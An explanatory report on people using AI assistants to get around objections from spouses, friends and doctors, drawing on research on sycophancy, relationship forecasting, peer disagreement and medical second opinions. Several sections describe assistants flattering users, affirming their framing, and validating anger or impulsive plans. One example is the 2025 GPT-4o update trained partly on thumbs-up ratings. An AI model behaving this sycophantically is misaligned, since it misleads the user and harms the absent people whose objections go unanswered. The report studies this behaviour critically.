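# Using AI Assistants to Get Around Other People's Objections

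## What does it mean to use an assistant to get around other people's objections?

People use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look up facts and draft emails, and also to ask what to do about a marriage, a job or a quarrel with a friend. Often someone has already objected to what the person asking wants to do. A husband may think a move is a mistake, or a colleague may think a complaint will backfire. The assistant gets only the account of the person who wants to go ahead, and it may well give the answer that person is hoping for.

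In this report, a user gets around an objection when someone in their life objects to what they believe, did or plan to do, and they take the matter to an assistant and let its agreement stand in for an answer to the objection. They then stop looking for an answer. This last part separates getting around an objection from ordinary consultation, since plenty of people hear an objection, consult an assistant and go back to the objector with something to say. The definition applies regardless of who is right or what the user's motive is. A user can get around an objection while sincerely believing that a neutral party has looked at the matter.

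### Dana and Lea

Two invented cases show what counts as getting around an objection and what doesn't. In the first, Dana wants to leave a salaried job and put the household savings into a café. Dana's spouse objects that the savings belong to both of them and would not last through a bad first winter. Dana's sister objects that Dana has never run a business. Late one evening Dana tells an assistant about the plan, the empty shop on the corner, the ten dull years in the office and the family that "isn't being supportive". The assistant praises the idea as courageous and sets out steps for the first three months. At breakfast Dana announces that the plan holds up, although the conversation with the assistant never mentioned the risk of a bad winter.

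Suppose instead that Dana had typed in the spouse's worry in the spouse's own words, worked out with the assistant how many months of poor takings the savings would cover, and brought the figures to breakfast. The assistant might have been just as encouraging, but Dana would have answered the objection, well or badly, and the spouse could have checked the figures and argued with them.

In the other case, Lea's partner objects to Lea seeing friends. The partner calls them a bad influence and treats every evening out as proof that Lea does not care about the relationship. Lea asks an assistant whether it is normal to want to see friends. The assistant says it is, and that a partner who tries to prevent it is a cause for concern. Lea goes out on Friday without reopening the argument.

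Lea's case also has an objection, an assistant and an agreement, but Dana's spouse has a stronger claim to an answer because the spouse owns part of the savings and will live with the result. Lea's partner wants a say over something that is Lea's own to decide, and more discussion may only give the partner another evening of control. Lea is seeking help against the objector, which is different from getting around an objection and is often wise. An assistant may not be able to tell the two cases apart, since it has only the user's text to go on, and Dana could describe an anxious spouse as controlling while Lea could describe a controlling partner as worried.

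Even plain affirmation can be worth having for people whose surroundings are hostile. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some participants valued the chatbots' agreeable tone, often because they had no comparable support from people. Others distrusted it, and one complained that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear". Both reactions make sense, and which one fits depends on who is objecting.

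### Second opinions and rehearsals

Dana's evening with the assistant resembles getting an ordinary second opinion, but a patient who goes to another doctor brings the same scan. The second doctor can contradict the first on the evidence, and the patient can take the disagreement back to the first doctor. The assistant had Dana's own description, which was missing the spouse's best point.

Rehearsal is easier to distinguish because it ends with the user talking to somebody. Khawaja (2026), in *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice*, describes people who draft messages after a conflict, soften the tone and practise how to make amends before they speak. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbots and emotional support, one user describes how they sort out their thoughts with AI, take a few notes, then "close the chat and bring them to therapy".

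Family therapists have an older term, triangulation, for bringing in a third party to ease tension between two people. A therapist interviewed in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) sees value in it, whether the third party is a friend or a bot, provided that the user asks something like "What is my role in the conflict?" The therapist warns that AI "never forces me back to deal with the issue with the person", which is almost the same as the third part of the definition. A single conversation can also come to fit the definition, starting as practice for a hard talk and ending with the user feeling that the talk is no longer necessary.

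### How an assistant differs from a friend

People told sympathetic friends their side of a story long before chatbots existed, so we should compare the assistant with the friend Dana might have phoned.

A friend may be asleep when someone wants to talk. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) identified constant availability and anonymity as themes in online discussions of using AI for emotional support, and Khawaja's typical user is awake at one in the morning, replaying an argument. Asking a friend can also be uncomfortable. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of people who use AI to plan their communication, one interviewee felt embarrassed asking people for help, as if owing them a favour, but did not feel this way with AI. The youth advocate Tanvi Kale adds a fear of being remembered at one's worst, and is relieved that a chatbot "won't carry your words into tomorrow".

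That privacy removes a check along with the embarrassment. A close friend of Dana's knows the spouse, may have heard the spouse's version, and will see both of them again if the café fails. The assistant has no contact with anyone else involved and nothing to lose. A friend who hears the plan a second time with the lease left out will probably notice. With an assistant, a user can start a new conversation, leave out the awkward detail, reword the question and get a reply unaffected by the earlier one.

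Sometimes asking AI privately protects the other people. A young woman quoted by KEYT had fallen out with her best friend and asked AI because she did not want anyone she knew to take sides. Most participants in *From Content to Strategy* reported that friends and family back them unconditionally when they ask about a relationship, which discourages them from questioning their own judgment. They saw AI as a neutral and rational third party. If they are right about their friends, a frank assistant would be an improvement. But their impression of AI is less reliable, since participants in the experiments described in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* rated flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective.

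### Sycophancy and social sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is researchers' term for an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Early tests used questions with a known answer. For example, a user writes that Nice is the capital of France, and the tester checks whether the model agrees. Personal disputes rarely have an answer to look up. For these, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *social sycophancy*, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", for example, the model can give them the comfort they wanted by replying that they did what was right for them.

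*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of *face*, the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. An answer can protect the user's face by praising them or by declining to impose on them. The paper lists five habits to look for: comforting without criticism, saying the user is in the right, hedging, suggesting only steps that change nothing, and accepting the user's framing of the question.

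Accepting the user's framing matters most when the critic is absent. A user who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker" has already decided that the coworker is the difficult one, and a list of tips reinforces that judgment. If Dana asks how to win over an unsupportive family, every reply that sounds useful treats the family as the obstacle. Lea is more exposed to an assistant's habit of suggesting steps that change nothing. The paper's example is an assistant that tells someone to breathe or talk things over when they ought to leave a toxic relationship. An answer can therefore be sycophantic and still fail a user who is right to leave.

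An assistant can agree with a user without being sycophantic, as when it tells Lea, correctly, that it is normal to see friends. A user can get around an objection even when the assistant's agreement is well founded, if they never answer the person who objected. Sycophancy makes this easier because a sycophantic assistant agrees more readily.

### How training on approval produces agreement

Developers shape an assistant's manner partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, and the developers then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. If people tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language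 Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how a bonus of this kind affects a model's behaviour. In an idealized version of the procedure, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have larger multipliers, on average, than other answers. When β is small, comparing average scores is enough to tell whether this will happen.

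Some invented numbers make the effect visible. Before training, a model sides with the user in half of its answers to a certain question, and every answer that does so scores half a point higher than every answer that does not. With β set at 2, the odds of siding with the user rise from 1 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, and the share of such answers goes from 50% to 73%. Had the model sided with the user only 1% of the time at the start, the same training would have brought it to a little under 3%. A model that firmly knows the capital of France therefore moves very little. Whether Dana should open a café is a question on which a model could easily go either way, and there a small bonus has the most room to work. (Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief, but the formula holds for any trait of an answer.)

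The size of the bonus for agreeing with users is less clear in practice than the usual story about flattery suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to mark how far each answer in three collections of human choices sided with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection built to sample diverse values in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

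One subset of these data is closer to Dana's case. When the user had made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, the gap widened to 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative in Community Alignment. So people don't reward flattery everywhere, but in Chatbot Arena, the only collection of votes from real users, they rewarded it heavily on the kind of question where an absent critic has the most to lose. A developer who trains a model on such votes will train that preference into it.

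Bhattacharjee and colleagues also traced agreement to two sources besides human votes. The first is the written list of values that developers increasingly have an AI judge use to score answers. In a test on one small model, lists that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony led to about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than lists that played those values down. The second source, information about the user, had a larger effect and acts after training. When the researchers placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Many assistants now keep a memory of their users, so someone who asks again "from scratch" may be asking a system that already has information about them.

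The best-known failure of training on approval is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update based on the users' response.

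OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI said the update had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the failure on too much weight given to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt when the user read it. Dana would very likely have given one that evening, months before anyone could know how the café's first winter went, and Dana's spouse had no way to rate the reply.

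OpenAI also learned that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" to a degree it had not seen a year earlier. Demand for agreement continued after the rollback. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that a majority of people picked the sycophantic AI when given a choice.

### How many people ask

Surveys show that asking AI for personal advice is common, though each measures something slightly different. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five did, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

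*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a higher figure for a broader question. In this May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, which is about one US adult in seven. Of the adult figures, this is the closest to Dana's or Lea's situation.

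*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study, published in November, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In that study, 68% had asked AI for advice, which could have been on any subject, including homework, and 33% had used it as a companion. A 2025 survey of US teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, covered by The Express Tribune, found that nearly three-quarters had used AI companions and half did so regularly. Half of all the teenagers surveyed also said they distrusted the advice. These self-reported answers suggest that wide use does not require much trust.

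Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an automated tool to sort a random sample of conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). About 6% sought personal guidance, meaning the user asked what they themselves should do. In the study, 22% of people mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends, professionals and digital sources.

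Neither of Anthropic's figures counts users who were trying to get around an objection. Users may mention a sister who supports them, or come straight from an argument and mention nobody. The surveys have the same gap, because they record whether people used AI for "advice" or "emotional support" but not whether anyone had objected first. The closest evidence is a youth survey described by KEYT, in which virtually every respondent traced their turn to AI to a specific crisis or "relational rupture". But one respondent's example was a missed invitation to a school dance, which involved no objection. No published study appears to measure how many people take an objection to an assistant and then never answer it.

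## How often are the people who object right?

Dana loses little by leaving the family's objections unanswered if they are usually wrong about such things, but if they are usually right, the late-night conversation with the assistant could cost the household its savings. No study appears to have counted how often everyday objections turn out to be correct. Counting would be hard, because people drop many plans after an objection and nobody learns how those plans would have gone. Psychologists have done better with student couples, because they can ask the couple and the people around them what they think, then wait to see whether the couple stays together.

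### Who foresees a breakup

The psychologists Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross compared how well students, their roommates and their parents predicted whether the students' relationships would last. They published the full work in 1999, and the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997) gives an early summary. In two studies of 74 students who had been dating for at least six months, all three groups answered the same questions about how serious, satisfied and in love the couple were, and listed the relationship's strengths and difficulties. MacDonald and Ross checked after six months, and again a year later, which couples were still together. The students had been the most optimistic and the least accurate, while roommates had been more accurate than parents.

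The students judged the quality of their own relationships more accurately than their parents and roommates did, according to the Daily Times' *Here's one way to tell if your relationship will last*. Despite knowing more, they made worse forecasts of whether the relationships would last, apparently because they dwelt on the strengths.

A roommate who is pessimistic about every couple could make more accurate predictions than an optimistic student, since many student relationships end. Such general pessimism doesn't help predict what will happen to a particular couple, but it can still be useful because people tend to ignore the general odds when they think about themselves. The textbook publisher Macmillan Learning describes a survey by L. A. Baker and R. E. Emery of 137 people applying for marriage licences. The applicants correctly estimated that half of marriages end in divorce, but most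 put their own chance of divorce at zero.

Friends' impressions of a relationship seem to help predict whether it will last. *Substituting the Forest for the Trees* (Agnew, Loving and Drigotas, 2001) followed 74 heterosexual couples who had been dating for a median of one year, and surveyed hundreds of their friends. Six months later, 15 of the 70 couples the researchers could still reach had broken up. A prediction that every couple would last would have been right for 55 of the 70, or 79%, so a simple accuracy score would reveal little. The researchers instead tested whether people's impressions of a relationship at the start were related to its later fate. Both the couples' and their friends' impressions were, and the friends' were markedly more negative. The woman's friends were especially good at picking out the relationships that would end. Timothy Loving told The Daily Texan in *UT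 professor offers insight on predicting lasting relationships* (2012) that once the researchers had those friends' reports, "we didn't have to ask anybody else".

Friends did better when the couple had told them more about the relationship, which suggests that their advantage came from hearing about it without having a stake in it. But nobody asked them to make a forecast or say whether they objected. In ordinary life, people choose whether to speak up. Some who do have noticed something serious and others simply want a different outcome, so a study that sends every friend a questionnaire can't show how accurate the people who speak up are.

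What friends think of a relationship can also differ from what the couple believes they think. *Perceived versus reported social referent approval and romantic relationship commitment and persistence* (Etcheverry, Le and Charania, 2008) compares the approval people perceive with the approval their friends and relatives report. Kee's master's thesis, *Does My Friend Like My Romantic Partner?* (2024), cites earlier work by the sociologist Diane Felmlee in which perceived approval affected a relationship's stability more than actual approval did. An assistant, too, has only the user's perception of what friends and relatives think.

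### Objections that make themselves come true

An objection can look accurate because it helped cause the problem it warned about. In *Revisiting the Romeo and Juliet Effect*, Sinclair, Hood and Wright (2014) tested the well-known finding that parental interference makes couples keener on each other. They followed 396 people for three to four months, using the original study's questions, and found no such effect. People who reported more interference or less approval also reported poorer relationships. Across 22 studies, approval was associated with more love and commitment, with average effects of 0.49 and 0.62 respectively, where 0.5 is conventionally considered medium. These correlations would arise if friends disapprove of bad relationships, if disapproval damages good ones, or both.

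Objections do seem to damage some relationships. For a master's thesis, *Balancing Opinions*, Wright (2009) ran experiments that varied whether parents and friends approved. In a survey experiment, both parents' and friends' opinions affected how people felt about their current relationship. In a virtual dating game, friends' opinions of a match influenced whom participants liked and chose. Florida Atlantic University's *Forbidden Friends Become Former Friends After Moms Voice Disapproval* describes a study of 394 Lithuanian pupils aged 9 to 14, in which friendships that mothers disapproved of often ended. A mother who predicted that such a friendship would end would have been right, but partly because her own disapproval helped end it.

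This problem is smaller for Dana than for a couple, because a spouse's doubts can damage a marriage but don't stop customers from coming to a café in January.

Gordon, Thorson and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that, after decades of research, their field still cannot accurately predict whether or when a specific relationship will end. The friends' advantage is an average over many couples, most of them students in North America. Staying together is also a crude test of whether an objector was right. If Lea's friends dislike the partner and Lea stays for fifteen unhappy years, a study of this kind would count the relationship as a success.

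### What other people can see

Couples are a special case, but a broader study also compared how well people judge themselves with how well others judge them. In Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), 165 people rated their own traits, were rated by four friends and up to four strangers, and took a set of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, where people strongly want to think well of themselves. Participants, friends and strangers judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well. By this pattern, Dana knows best how miserable the office has become, while Dana's sister may know better whether Dana has the abilities needed to run a business.

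Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross studied reasoning rather than traits. In the three experiments of *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), 693 participants reasoned about either their own or a friend's relationship problem, such as a partner's infidelity. They reasoned more wisely about the friend's. The researchers counted reasoning as wise when people admitted the limits of what they knew, considered how others saw the matter, and looked for compromise and possible change. The gap disappeared when participants viewed their own problem from a distance, as if it belonged to someone else. The experiments measured how people reasoned, not whether they reached the right answer. The finding also favours only objectors who are outside the problem, such as Dana's sister. Dana's spouse, whose savings are at stake, and Lea's partner are both thinking about problems of their own.

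Buehler and colleagues (1994) found that people expected to finish their own tasks sooner than they did, because they pictured how the work would go and gave little thought to how earlier work had gone. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to connect relevant past experience with their predictions. Observers relied more on the past, but they overestimated how long others would take. According to *On the psychology of self-prediction*, people who want to improve their finances underestimate what they will spend and overestimate what they will save. Dana is therefore probably overestimating how long the savings will last, and the sister may be underestimating it.

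### Good reasons to discount an objector

The evidence so far concerns people who could see something relevant. Other objections have little to do with the plan, and prejudice is the plainest example. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (2025), a study of 757 people, starts from the fact that intercultural couples still face disapproval and discrimination from people around them. Objections can also come from milder conventions. In studies reported in the dissertation *And this relationship is just right*, people approved more of a friend's relationship when it seemed to have gone through the usual stages in the usual order. A couple who moved in together before meeting each other's parents might hear doubts that have more to do with the order of events than with the couple.

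When a whole town shares a prejudice, ten objections may be no better evidence than one. *I had nobody to turn to*, the November 2026 study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbots, includes respondents in this position. Jacob Hobbs and colleagues surveyed 73 people through the online platform Prolific, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about 15 situations involving mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships. One lesbian respondent, who had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary, wrote "I live in a rural, religious area" and felt the chatbot was less likely to be biased than anyone they met day to day. Another, who was still in the closet and couldn't ask a friend, had asked a chatbot how sexual orientation might change after transitioning. Several respondents had no one else to go to.

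LGBTQ+ respondents were nevertheless less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, by an average of 8.5 percentage points in a given situation and 10 points where the situation concerned a relationship. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the true gap for relationships could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 22 points. Some of those who didn't use chatbots had friends or family they preferred to ask. The respondents who turned to chatbots because they had no one else to ask are therefore a minority with a particular need, and we can learn little from them about how most LGBTQ+ people take advice. The survey also recorded only the respondents' side, so it doesn't show how often the people around them were wrong.

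Someone who rejects one group's objections can still consult other people rather than rely only on a chatbot. In *When Your Friends and Family Disapprove Your Romantic Partner*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Karen Blair reports that people in same-sex relationships perceive less support from their families than people in mixed-sex ones, but no less from their friends. When Blair's team compared the two sources of support, only friends' support predicted how well the relationship was going and how healthy the person was. Someone whose parents object on principle may have friends who know the partner and can be frank.

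Judging an objection takes more care when the objector has a personal interest. A participant called Amina, interviewed for *Addressing the elephant in the room*, told her mother that she liked a cousin. Her mother dismissed the match because the two families were in conflict, which isn't evidence of whether the cousin would make a good husband. But a personal interest can also lead an objector to look more closely. Dana's spouse has more reason to have checked the accounts than someone with nothing to lose.

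Objectors also talk to each other. In the study by Sinclair and colleagues, the approval people perceived from parents and from friends correlated at 0.69, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. Part of that overlap may arise because the same person reported both, part because parents and friends could see the same relationship, and part because they talked about it. If Dana's spouse phoned Dana's sister before the sister objected, their two objections are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

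Finally, an objector can be right about the facts and wrong about what the user should do, because they don't know what the user cares about. Dana's sister may be correct that the café will probably close within three years, but Dana might still prefer three years running it to another ten in the office. The sister's forecast should affect Dana's estimate of the odds, but it can't determine how much the attempt is worth to Dana. If the savings are shared, Dana's spouse should also have a say, even though the spouse's preferences aren't evidence about whether the café will succeed.

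### When two people disagree, should either one move?

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of Dana's problem, in which two *epistemic peers* discover that they disagree. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen holds that neither should stay confident, because the first friend's only reason to favour $43 is that it was their own answer, and the same goes for the second friend and $45. Adam Elga turns this into a rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before working on a question, you could estimate how likely you would be to be right if you and the other person came to disagree in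 this way. Elga's rule is that once you do disagree, you should be exactly that confident in your answer. With a peer, that is one half. Elga argues that otherwise a person could look back over many disagreements, decide each time that the other had been wrong, and conclude that they were the better judge without ever checking an answer.

Thomas Kelly objects that this lets opinions crowd out the evidence they are about. For example, the evidence might support a 20% chance that Dana's café survives. The sister correctly concludes 20%, Dana concludes 80%, and each treats the other as a peer. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, and the sister has abandoned a correct reading because Dana made a mistake. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly argues that a peer's disagreement is some evidence of error, but that what one should believe also depends on the original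 evidence, so the person who read it well may be entitled to move less. He accepts that enough peers who reached their views independently can outweigh one's own reading.

The usual reply is that each party feels it was the one who read the evidence well. I don't think Dana needs to settle the matter, because neither view is very reassuring. Christensen and Elga would say Dana should become less confident. Kelly would let Dana stand firm only if Dana had judged the evidence correctly, and Dana never looked at what happens in a bad winter.

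Real objectors are seldom exact peers. The spouse knows the accounts, the sister knows Dana, and perhaps none of the three knows the café trade. Elga's rule still applies, since the probability that the objector is right need not be one half. How much an objection should change Dana's mind depends on how much more likely the objector was to raise it if the plan was bad than if it was good.

### Dismissing an objector fairly

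Under Christensen's *independence* requirement, a person deciding how much weight someone's opinion deserves has to set aside the reasoning that led to their own opinion on the disputed point. A diner who calculates that each person owes $43 can't conclude that a friend is bad at sums tonight just because the friend got $45. It would be fair to doubt the friend for having drunk most of the wine, or for answering $450, which is more than the whole bill.

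People often break this rule. Kee describes research in which people attributed others' disapproval of their relationship to bias because they considered their own view impartial. Kee also describes a fairer practice, in which young adults gave less weight to their parents' objections if the parents had previously objected to a relationship that went well. A track record is independent of the current dispute, although one relationship is a short record.

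Critics of the requirement point out that some disputes involve so many connected beliefs that, once a person has set them all aside, little is left with which to judge anyone. Elga discusses two people who disagree about abortion and nearly every related moral question, and accepts that neither has to regard the other as a peer. That may be reasonable, but it also makes it easy for anyone who disagrees with their family about enough things to dismiss their family's objections.

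Dana says the family isn't "being supportive", but that isn't a reason to discount their objections if the only sign of it is that they object to the café. Stronger evidence would be that Dana's spouse has opposed every change for ten years, including those that worked out. That history would give Dana a reason to put less weight on the spouse's general unease, but it wouldn't change how long the savings would last. Dana can check that with a bank statement, so it matters little who raised it.

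Lea has better grounds for discounting the objection. Lea's partner treats every evening out as proof that Lea does not care, whoever the friends are and whatever they did. Because the partner would object in any case, the objection is almost no evidence about the friends, and Lea can see this without first deciding what they are like. Objecting to a partner's friends is not enough by itself to show that someone is controlling, because some friends are a bad influence.

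The partner is also trying to separate Lea from her friends, and friends tended to see a relationship most clearly in the study by Agnew and colleagues. If Lea still wonders whether there is some truth in the complaint, a cousin who knows her friends and has no reason to please the partner would be worth asking.

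## Do people seek second opinions to learn or to be confirmed?

When Dana opened the assistant that evening, two people had already objected to the café. Dana may have wanted to find out whether they were right, or to hear somebody say they were wrong. The second motive leads to *confirmation seeking*, which means choosing sources or wording questions to get agreement rather than to find out whether one is right. An onlooker could easily confuse the two motives, and so could Dana. Medicine offers the most evidence on how to tell them apart, because patients who doubt one doctor often see another, and researchers can compare the two opinions.

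### What patients want from a second doctor

*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications on cancer patients who had asked for a second opinion themselves. The most common motive was to have the diagnosis or treatment plan confirmed, or to be reassured about it. Between 49% and 81% of patients gave this reason, depending on the survey. Many also wanted to see the best doctor or hear what other specialists would advise (46% to 70%), or to get more information (24% to 75%).

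"Confirmation" is ambiguous here. A patient who wants a plan confirmed may be checking it and ready to hear that it is wrong, or may have already accepted it and want to stop worrying. The surveys put both kinds of patient in the same category.

Some patients say they seek a second opinion in the hope of a different answer. Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies from several branches of medicine in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*. At one neurological clinic, 59% of those seeking a second opinion hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. Among patients at an eye hospital, 41% had come because their first doctor told them that no treatment was possible or that the outlook was poor. Like Dana, these patients heard something unwelcome and looked for someone who might contradict it. They may be right to do so, since the first doctor could have missed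 something.

A second doctor disagrees with the first fairly often. Payne, Singh and colleagues (2014) found in *Patient-Initiated Second Opinions* that a second opinion typically confirms the first, but that 10% to 62% of second opinions bring a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. The range is wide because the studies covered very different patients. Doctors disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis. In a Dutch study of 188 people with lung cancer, the two opinions differed on the diagnosis in 9% of cases and on the treatment in 37%.

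A different opinion isn't necessarily a better one, and Payne and colleagues found that researchers had rarely followed patients long enough to learn which doctor was right. Some second opinions have clearly helped, though. Jahanzeb describes an American study of patients who had no diagnosis of breast cancer and asked for a second reading of their scans. The first reading had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed after the second.

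A second doctor's relationships and habits can also affect their opinion. Dutch cancer specialists said in interviews that they avoided mentioning minor disagreements with the first doctor to protect their relationship with a colleague who had referred the patient. In an American survey of 238 men with prostate cancer, surgery made up 71% of urologists' recommendations at the first opinion and 91% at the second, with an increase even among men with low-risk disease. Two urologists may both recommend surgery because they share a specialty.

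Patients nevertheless act on second opinions. In one of the surveys that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed, 68% of patients said they would change their treatment at least partly if the second opinion differed from the first. In another, second opinions led 42% of cancer patients to change treatment. Neither figure shows whether patients are as willing to follow a second opinion they dislike as one they had hoped for.

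A Dutch study of 70 cancer patients offers better evidence on this question. About two-thirds of those with advanced disease had expected the second doctor to reach a different conclusion, but most received an opinion that was largely or completely the same as the first. They were less uncertain afterward but no less anxious. So people can hope for one answer and still learn from a different one, provided the person they ask is free to give it.

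### Checking the doctor with an assistant

Many patients now ask an AI assistant about a doctor's advice, which is quicker and cheaper than seeing another specialist. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports a survey of 5,660 US adults in late 2025, a quarter of whom had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 56% said one reason was that they preferred to do their own research after seeing a doctor, and about a fifth said a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored in the past. "Research" could mean looking up a word the doctor used or looking for grounds to refuse prescribed tablets, and respondents weren't asked which.

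Nearly half of the recent users said AI had made them more confident about talking to a provider or asking questions, but 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. A survey by the health research organisation KFF, reported by TribLive, found that 58% of adults who asked AI about physical health followed up with a professional, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health. Some of those who did not follow up will have had minor problems such as a cold. Others may have let the assistant's answer replace a doctor's, as Dana did with the spouse's objection.

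Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, asked 48 Chinese adults what they did when an AI and their doctor disagreed. The interviewees typically asked questions about small differences, or went to another doctor. One had learned from an AI that irrigation might relieve an inflamed gum. The next day, the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient, who was afraid of extraction, asked whether they could try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. The patient wanted a particular answer, but asked someone who could examine the tooth and say no.

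In another case, an AI suggested that a patient's radiating pain might be shingles, while a doctor who saw no rash recommended a breast examination. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. The patient trusted the first doctor less afterwards, but had still gone to a doctor to settle the question. These accounts are self-reported, and two-thirds of the interviewees were 25 or younger, so the study is better evidence of what patients can do with an assistant than of how often they do it.

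Doctors' accounts are more mixed. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (2026), Korean psychiatrists reported that patients checked the psychiatrists' advice against a chatbot's or asked for medicines that a chatbot had recommended. Patients sometimes trusted the psychiatrist more when the chatbot agreed, but some lost confidence in the diagnosis or stopped following the treatment when it disagreed.

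The largest experiment on the subject took place at a public hospital in China and covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of those patients used it. Even so, the patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with the consultation and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although the survey samples were small and several of these estimates are imprecise. The doctors also reported that these patients complied less, but said they described their symptoms more clearly.

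The chatbot in that experiment had a slant that had little to do with flattery. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, while it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability for a bad prescription. Access to the chatbot shifted patients' visits to the doctor in the same direction, reducing the share that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raising the share that included tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Overuse of antibiotics is well documented, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, and patients who complied less weren't always making a mistake. But they were unlikely to know about the chatbot's slant.

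### How far people move towards advice

A hospital can't control what advice a patient receives, so psychologists who want to measure its influence use simpler questions. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* expresses how far the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

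Suppose Dana thinks the savings would cover twelve months of poor takings, the spouse says six, and Dana then settles on ten and a half. The weight of advice is (10.5 − 12) / (6 − 12) = 0.25, so Dana has moved a quarter of the way towards the spouse's figure. A weight of 0 would mean that Dana had ignored the spouse, 0.5 would mean meeting in the middle, and 1 would mean adopting the spouse's figure.

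Dana's 0.25 is typical. In most such experiments, people move only 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this *egocentric discounting*. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate and can only guess at the reasons behind someone else's.

Discounting another person's estimate can make the final one less accurate. If the savings would in fact last eight months, Dana's first estimate of twelve was four months too high and the spouse's estimate of six was two months too low. The midpoint, nine, is off by only one month because the two errors partly cancel. Dana's revised estimate of ten and a half is off by two and a half months.

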